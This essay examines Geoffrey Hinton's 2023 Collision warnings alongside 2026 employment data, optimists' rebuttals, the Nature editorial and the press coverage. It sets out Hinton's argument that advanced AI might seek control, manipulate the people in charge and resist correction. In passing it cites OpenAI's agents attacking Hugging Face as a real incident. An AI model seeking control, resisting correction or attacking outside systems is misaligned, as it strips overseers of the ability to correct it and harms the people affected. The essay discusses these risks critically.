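CTV News reported Hinton's warning alongside a more reassuring view from Anil Verma, an emeritus professor of industrial relations at the University of Toronto. Verma expected employers to use AI to replace individual tasks more often than whole jobs. He thought some jobs would disappear, as in earlier waves of technology, but gradually enough for people to adapt. He said this on 24 May, five weeks before the Collision interview, so he wasn't replying to Hinton.

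AI can still eliminate jobs when it replaces tasks rather than whole jobs. If ten people write product descriptions and AI takes over half of each person's work, five people could do the rest. The other five keep their jobs only if the company wants about twice as many descriptions or finds them other work.

Verma's point about pace is stronger, and one of Hinton's mistakes supports it. In 2016 Hinton predicted that within five years AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images, and said that people should stop training radiologists. He admitted to Thompson in 2024 that the prediction was wrong. He said he had overestimated short-term progress and that medicine is very slow to take up new things. He then gave the prediction another five to ten years.

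### What had happened to jobs by 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and tracked employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

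They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, employment for these young workers ended about 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others.

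About half of this 19% gap, the study's best-known result, comes from growth in other jobs. Most of the fall in exposed jobs came from employers hiring fewer young people, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% of the young workers in those jobs lost them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Two details suggest that AI played a part. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. The gap also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so higher borrowing costs are not a good explanation.

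However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the gap as a measure of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and Britain.

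*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms, so the fall in hiring doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs disappear each year.

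Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, French employers expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The Canadian evidence is less worrying. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They couldn't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic recovery, population change and trade tensions with the United States.

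In November 2026 another Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI explained the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a wider problem for young Canadians. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI are having increasing trouble finding work.

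So far Verma's forecast has been more accurate than a forecast of mass unemployment. But adapting is harder for someone who can't get a first job, and a firm that stops hiring beginners may later run short of experienced staff. Because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, these figures can't test Hinton's argument about it.

### "Socialism"

Hinton expected AI to increase productivity greatly but thought workers would see little of the benefit. Arab News quotes him as saying, "The wealth isn't going to go to the people doing the work." This could happen even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys. If a company needs fewer people for the same output, its owners can keep the savings unless workers have the bargaining power to claim a share.

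Hinton's remedy on stage was "socialism". Hemmadi reports it as his answer to joblessness and Engadget as his answer to inequality. He told Thompson in 2024 that he had advised officials at 10 Downing Street that Britain would need something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He regarded this advice as socialism too, though it was more limited than the word suggests.

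A basic income doesn't require the state to own companies, and Hinton told Thompson that he wasn't totally against the pursuit of profit, as long as governments regulate it. The difficulty is paying for a basic income, because countries like Britain or Canada may struggle to tax the profits if most of them go to a few American companies. A basic income also wouldn't give people the status or sense of purpose that some people get from their jobs.

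Hinton also expected AI to give everyone a private tutor like the one his parents had hired for him, after which he went from struggling with German to the top of the class. When Thompson asked whether AI tutoring might offset the inequality, Hinton expressed only "some hope".

### Plumbing

When Thompson asked which careers young people should plan for, Hinton answered "plumbing". marie reports that he explained this with a story about carpenters. He said making furniture is fun but "a complete dead loss" as a living, because machines can do it. Carpenters are still useful, he said, for repairing furniture and fitting shelves into old houses where nothing is quite square.

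Hinton was joking a little about plumbing, although Engadget told its readers that he wasn't. Thompson recalled in 2024 that just before they went on stage in Toronto, he had asked Hinton what his 14-year-old son should do for a living, and Hinton had said that the boy should be a plumber. Hinton replied that he was "being somewhat humorous", but that he did think plumbing would last longer than most professions. He said that AI was worst at physical manipulation, though it was "getting better quickly".

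The carpenter story is more convincing than the general advice to work with one's hands. Carpenters lost furniture-making to machines because a factory can make the same table thousands of times, but they kept the work on houses because every house is different. *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (2026), a Statistics Canada study of the skilled trades, makes a related distinction between AI, which can do complex mental work, and automation, which does simple routine work, so a manual job can be safe from one and not the other.

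Hinton didn't expect plumbers' jobs to be safe for ever. In 2024 he said AI would overtake people at different things at different times, and that physical manipulation would be "one of the later things". Even a robot that did well on an orderly production line might struggle under an old sink.

Plumbing therefore still looks like a sensible choice for a young person who would enjoy it. But it can't work for everyone who might otherwise have worked in an office, because towns need a limited number of plumbers. If many people followed Hinton's advice, plumbers' pay would probably fall long before a robot could do the work.

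## The more optimistic speakers and the press reports

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, and Elad Gil, a start-up investor, shared a panel on the conference's first day, before Hinton spoke. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Inflection AI, gave his views in an interview on 29 June, the day after Hinton spoke. Reporters put these optimists' remarks next to Hinton's, which can make them read like an exchange, but he never debated them at Collision.

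Guo and Gil were partly responding to the March letter calling for a pause in AI training. Harris reports in *Artificial intelligence is here. Are you ready for it?* that Michael Isikoff of Yahoo News raised the letter.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Guo asked what exactly the path to existential risk was "in any near term", and compared fearing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. She was paraphrasing the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has used the comparison since 2015. Her question was fair, because Hinton had given a reason why an AI might seek control but hadn't explained how the chatbots of June 2023 would lead to an AI that could gain it.

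The point about timing relates to Hinton's first premise, that AI will become smarter than people, and the two may not have disagreed much about that. Prakash reports that Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away. Someone can believe that and still see no path to catastrophe in the next few years.

They differed over what to do in the meantime. Mars would fill up over generations, in plain view, and nobody was spending billions to fill it, whereas companies were spending billions on smarter AI. Hinton wanted research into how that AI could go wrong to happen before it arrived. If that research takes as long as building the technology, it's too late to start once the path is visible. Guo's objection also doesn't address Hinton's other three premises. The path is easier to see now than in 2023, before incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents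 on Hugging Face.

### People in charge

Gil listed horrors of the twentieth century that happened without AI. "That was people doing terrible things to other people," BetaKit quotes him as saying, and he called claims that AI would change "the human dynamic" for the worse "really overblown". He is right about the history, but it doesn't support his conclusion, because people who do terrible things can do more of them with better tools. This is Hinton's worry about misuse. The history doesn't rebut the takeover argument either, since that argument doesn't require people to behave any worse than they always have.

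Gil's other argument, that "there will be human decision makers on the most critical tasks," was better. It addresses Hinton's fourth premise, that people may be unable to stop an AI that seeks control. But Gil was predicting what companies and armies will choose to do while competing with one another. A person who approves advice they can't check isn't deciding much, and Hinton expected a smarter system to be good at manipulating whoever was in charge. In September 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported Satya Nadella's demand that people stay in control of advanced AI, which suggests that he didn't take for granted the human control Gil had predicted.

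Gil agreed with Hinton about the long run. By September 2023, in *AI Regulation*, he was calling himself "a short term AI optimist, and a long term AI doomer", and he wrote that AI is an existential risk over decades. He wanted most regulation to wait until the risk was "actual". By Hinton's argument, that could be too late, because a system dangerous enough to convince everyone might also be able to resist correction. Gil made exceptions for export controls on chip-making technology and for confidential reporting of AI incidents and close calls. The reports would at least help a government notice when the risk had become actual.

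### The panic over electricity

Arjun Sethi, a co-founder of the investment firm Tribe Capital, told an interviewer that newspapers had once panicked about electricity in the home, but that electricity then raised productivity and lifted people out of poverty. He expected AI to do the same.

Examples like this show that public alarm is weak evidence of danger. They can't show much more, because other early alarms, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, were right. Domestic electricity did kill people, and it became safer partly because of fuses, insulation and wiring rules. Electricity also has no goals, so anyone who compares AI to it assumes that Hinton's second and third premises are false. Sethi isn't reported to have argued against either premise.

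Sethi accepted that people shouldn't "ignore the negatives" but said that regulation shouldn't concentrate on an event with a tiny chance of happening. That would be sensible if the chance were known to be tiny, but Sethi based his view mostly on distrust of specialists. He said many of them hadn't expected AI to get as far as it had. This is true of Hinton, who until shortly before March 2023 had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. But Hinton had expected progress to be slower than it was, so his mistake gives little reason to think the risk is small.

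### Regulatory capture

Guo also objected that many calls for quick regulation of a new industry "are really about regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the established companies it was meant to restrain.

Gil's post correctly describes two ways in which rules favour such companies. A large company can afford to comply when a start-up can't, and regulators may treat an industry leniently if they hope it will hire them later. His example of nuclear power is less convincing. He wrote that the American regulator had approved no new reactor design since the 1970s, but it certified one in 1997 and several more later. And if a regulator did block a whole industry, it would also hurt the established companies.

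The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is a poor example of regulatory capture, because a pause would have held back the leader, OpenAI, and let other companies catch up. That might have suited a rival such as Elon Musk, who signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Guo's suspicion is more plausible for the letter's longer-term demands for audits, certification and new regulators, all of which cost money.

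The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories of the extinction statement. Their signatures make it look more suspicious at first, but it doesn't propose any regulation. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) also cites a Time report that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act. A company might do this because it wants to shape the rules or doesn't want them.

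Investors at Collision disagreed about whether a few companies would continue to dominate AI. Arab News quotes Leigh Marie Braswell of Kleiner Perkins, who expected that in five years the best general models would still come from the few companies with enough capital. Zachary Bratun-Glennon of Gradient Ventures foresaw "millions of models". If Braswell was right, the cost of training will keep most start-ups from competing with the leading companies, whether or not regulation also helps those companies.

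The argument doesn't address any of Hinton's four premises, though it may have merit as a warning about regulation. A danger can be real even if a company profits from it. Hinton also asked on stage that big companies put far more of their resources into safety, which would have cost them money.

Investors have motives too. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, points out that venture capitalists who oppose regulation stand to gain from its absence. BetaKit cites a PitchBook survey in which nearly three-quarters of responding investors had put money into AI. This doesn't make Guo, Gil or Sethi wrong, but it means they can't settle the matter by questioning other people's motives.

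### Agreeing with Hinton, up to a point

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, had called the pause letter absurd. When asked on stage about the risks, he said that he listened to Hinton and called him "the smartest person I've ever met and worked with". He shared Hinton's concern about existential risk, though to a lesser degree, and wanted the public to talk more about nearer-term problems.

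Gomez was blunter that October. CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* quotes a blog post in which he called "stoking existential fear of AI" a distraction. He named three priorities: protecting sensitive data, reducing bias and misinformation, and knowing when to keep people in the loop. The third is closer to Hinton's concern than Gomez suggested, since any defence against a takeover would probably build on methods for overseeing today's models. Speaking in Toronto the same day, Hinton didn't think oversight would be enough. He said systems much more intelligent than people would get control if they wanted it, so the task was to "stop them ever wanting to get control".

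Suleyman had signed the extinction statement a few weeks before Collision. At the conference he said that the existential threat deserved some attention, but he was more alarmed by synthetic media, which could "destabilize elections". His company announced that day that it had raised $1.3 billion. In September he called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" and said people should instead discuss issues such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. Yet, according to Confino, he also wanted to limit AI's ability to improve itself, perhaps by requiring a licence for such work, as for handling anthrax. Self-improvement is one of the main ways AI might become much smarter than people, so Suleyman's proposals resembled Hinton's more than his language did.

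By 2026 the language had changed too. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported his warning that September. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "if we can't align it we should not build it", which is stricter than anything Hinton reportedly asked for in Toronto.

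Other speakers emphasized benefits and safeguards. Engadget reports that Colin Murdoch, Google DeepMind's business chief, cited his company's work on proteins, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and malaria vaccines. He said he was open to regulation that left room for "amazing breakthroughs". Morgan McGuire, chief scientist of the games platform Roblox, said the company always launched generative AI tools with content moderation and used diverse training data.

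Hinton did not dispute the benefits. McGuire's safeguards are useful against bias and abusive content, but they wouldn't do much about an AI that was pursuing its own goals. Murdoch also looked forward to artificial general intelligence, a single system able to solve many kinds of problem, so his hopes depended on something close to Hinton's first premise. Murdoch's own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed the extinction statement.

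Tessa Lau, who runs the construction-robot company Dusty Robotics, rejected that premise, at least for her industry. "Construction people are way smarter than robots are ever going to be," Harris quotes her as saying. She argued that a crowded building site takes constant negotiation between people who know it well. This is good evidence about the robots of 2023, and it fits Hinton's advice about plumbing, but it can't show that robots will never be as smart as construction workers.

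Joshua Wöhle of the learning platform Mindstone was less reassuring than some of the other entrepreneurs. He told the audience that automation was about to accelerate, citing a World Economic Forum survey in which employers expected machines to do 42% of business tasks by 2027. The expected increase was modest, since the same employers estimated that machines already did 34%.

### The Nature editorial

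On 27 June, the day before Hinton's interview, Nature published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. marie quotes its claim that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and hinders regulation of the harms AI is already causing. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded similarly to Hinton, warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science".

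Hinton brought up the editorial on stage, saying it had "compared existential risks with actual risks, implying the existential risk wasn't actual". He was right about the wording. A risk is a chance of harm, so it can be actual before anything has gone wrong. A house with bad wiring, for example, is at risk of fire even when it isn't burning. But this answers only part of the editorial, because even if existential risk is real, talk about it could still crowd out talk about bias and suit the big companies.

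Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the crowding-out complaint by arguing that people can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued for talking about both. A person can plainly do this, but it's less clear that a parliament or a front page has room for both.

Price and Connelly also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation as a comparison, where about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give roughly one accident in 10 million flights (more exactly, 12 million). They offered this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. By that standard, Sethi's "tiny chance" would have to be below one in 10 million to be acceptable, but he gave no figure.

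But nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely, and a rule that required it could forbid almost any technology for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. Price and Connelly rely on expertise to prevent this. They think this risk deserves attention because leading scientists in the field are warning about it, and they compare those scientists to the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since the engineers were familiar with the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the kind of AI in question. Both men had ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Connelly directed, so they too had an interest in the subject.

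### Seven reports of one talk

Readers who weren't in Toronto met different versions of Hinton depending on where they read about him.

| Report | Led with | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Arab News | Governments should stop machines taking control | Bias, battle robots, echo chambers, plumbing |
| The Canadian Press (Deschamps) | A period of huge uncertainty | Plumbing, the Nature editorial |
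| CTV News | The same uncertainty, then the six harms | The investors, the Nature editorial |
| The Logic (Hemmadi) | AI progress is "probably good", under a headline about existential risk | Echo chambers, plumbing, LeCun |
| Engadget | Doubt that good AI will beat bad AI | The investors, the 99-to-one ratio |
| BetaKit | Investors and experts disagree | Job loss, battle robots |
| Web Summit (marie) | Preparing for AI smarter than people | Battle robots, echo chambers |

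The coverage partly supports the Nature editorial. All seven reports mention existential risk, but only CTV News, Hemmadi and Engadget do more than mention bias, and AFP omits it. Hinton had presented six harms, so the reporters were partly responsible for the imbalance. Limited coverage of bias also doesn't show that regulators neglected it.

AFP turned a tentative suggestion by Hinton into a demand, and gave governments a job that he had given mainly to developers. Its headline had him urging governments to stop a machine takeover, and its first sentence had him telling them to step in, but he never mentions governments in the remarks AFP quotes. The University of Toronto prints the suggestion that AFP omitted, that the government "could maybe encourage" big companies to do more. The headline would have suited his later statements better.

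Smaller changes in wording also affected the meaning. Five of the other reports and the University of Toronto have Hinton saying that the risk is "not just science fiction", which allows that it is partly speculative. AFP's version, "not science fiction", denies that it is speculative at all. On inequality, Engadget quotes him as saying that AI would make "the rich richer and the poor poorer", which means that poor people would become worse off. In AFP's version, the wealth would make "the rich richer and not the poorer", which is garbled but seems to mean only that poor people wouldn't gain.

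### Which letter did Hinton sign?

The clearest error is in the organiser's own report, where marie writes that Hinton signed the March letter along with Musk. Prakash, writing in May 2023, states that Hinton did not sign it. Hinton also opposed the letter's main demand, telling Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity*. He did sign the one-sentence extinction statement, where his name comes first.

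BetaKit names the right document but groups it with open letters "lobbying for a pause", although the document doesn't mention a pause. The March letter did call for one, but Harris describes it as a pause in AI research and development, whereas the letter says that it "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". A reader who relied on these accounts might conclude that Hinton wanted AI research to stop.

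He said nearly the opposite in Toronto. Hemmadi quotes him as saying, "Progress in AI is inevitable, and is probably good," and then that people "seriously ought to worry" about its bad side effects. CTV News printed the warning but left out his remark that progress is probably good.

Of the seven press reports, only Engadget's included Hinton's admission that he had said little about good uses of AI, such as fighting climate change. It was also the only one to quote him on why he would still have been building multimodal models if he had stayed at Google: "I love this stuff. How can you not love making intelligent things?"
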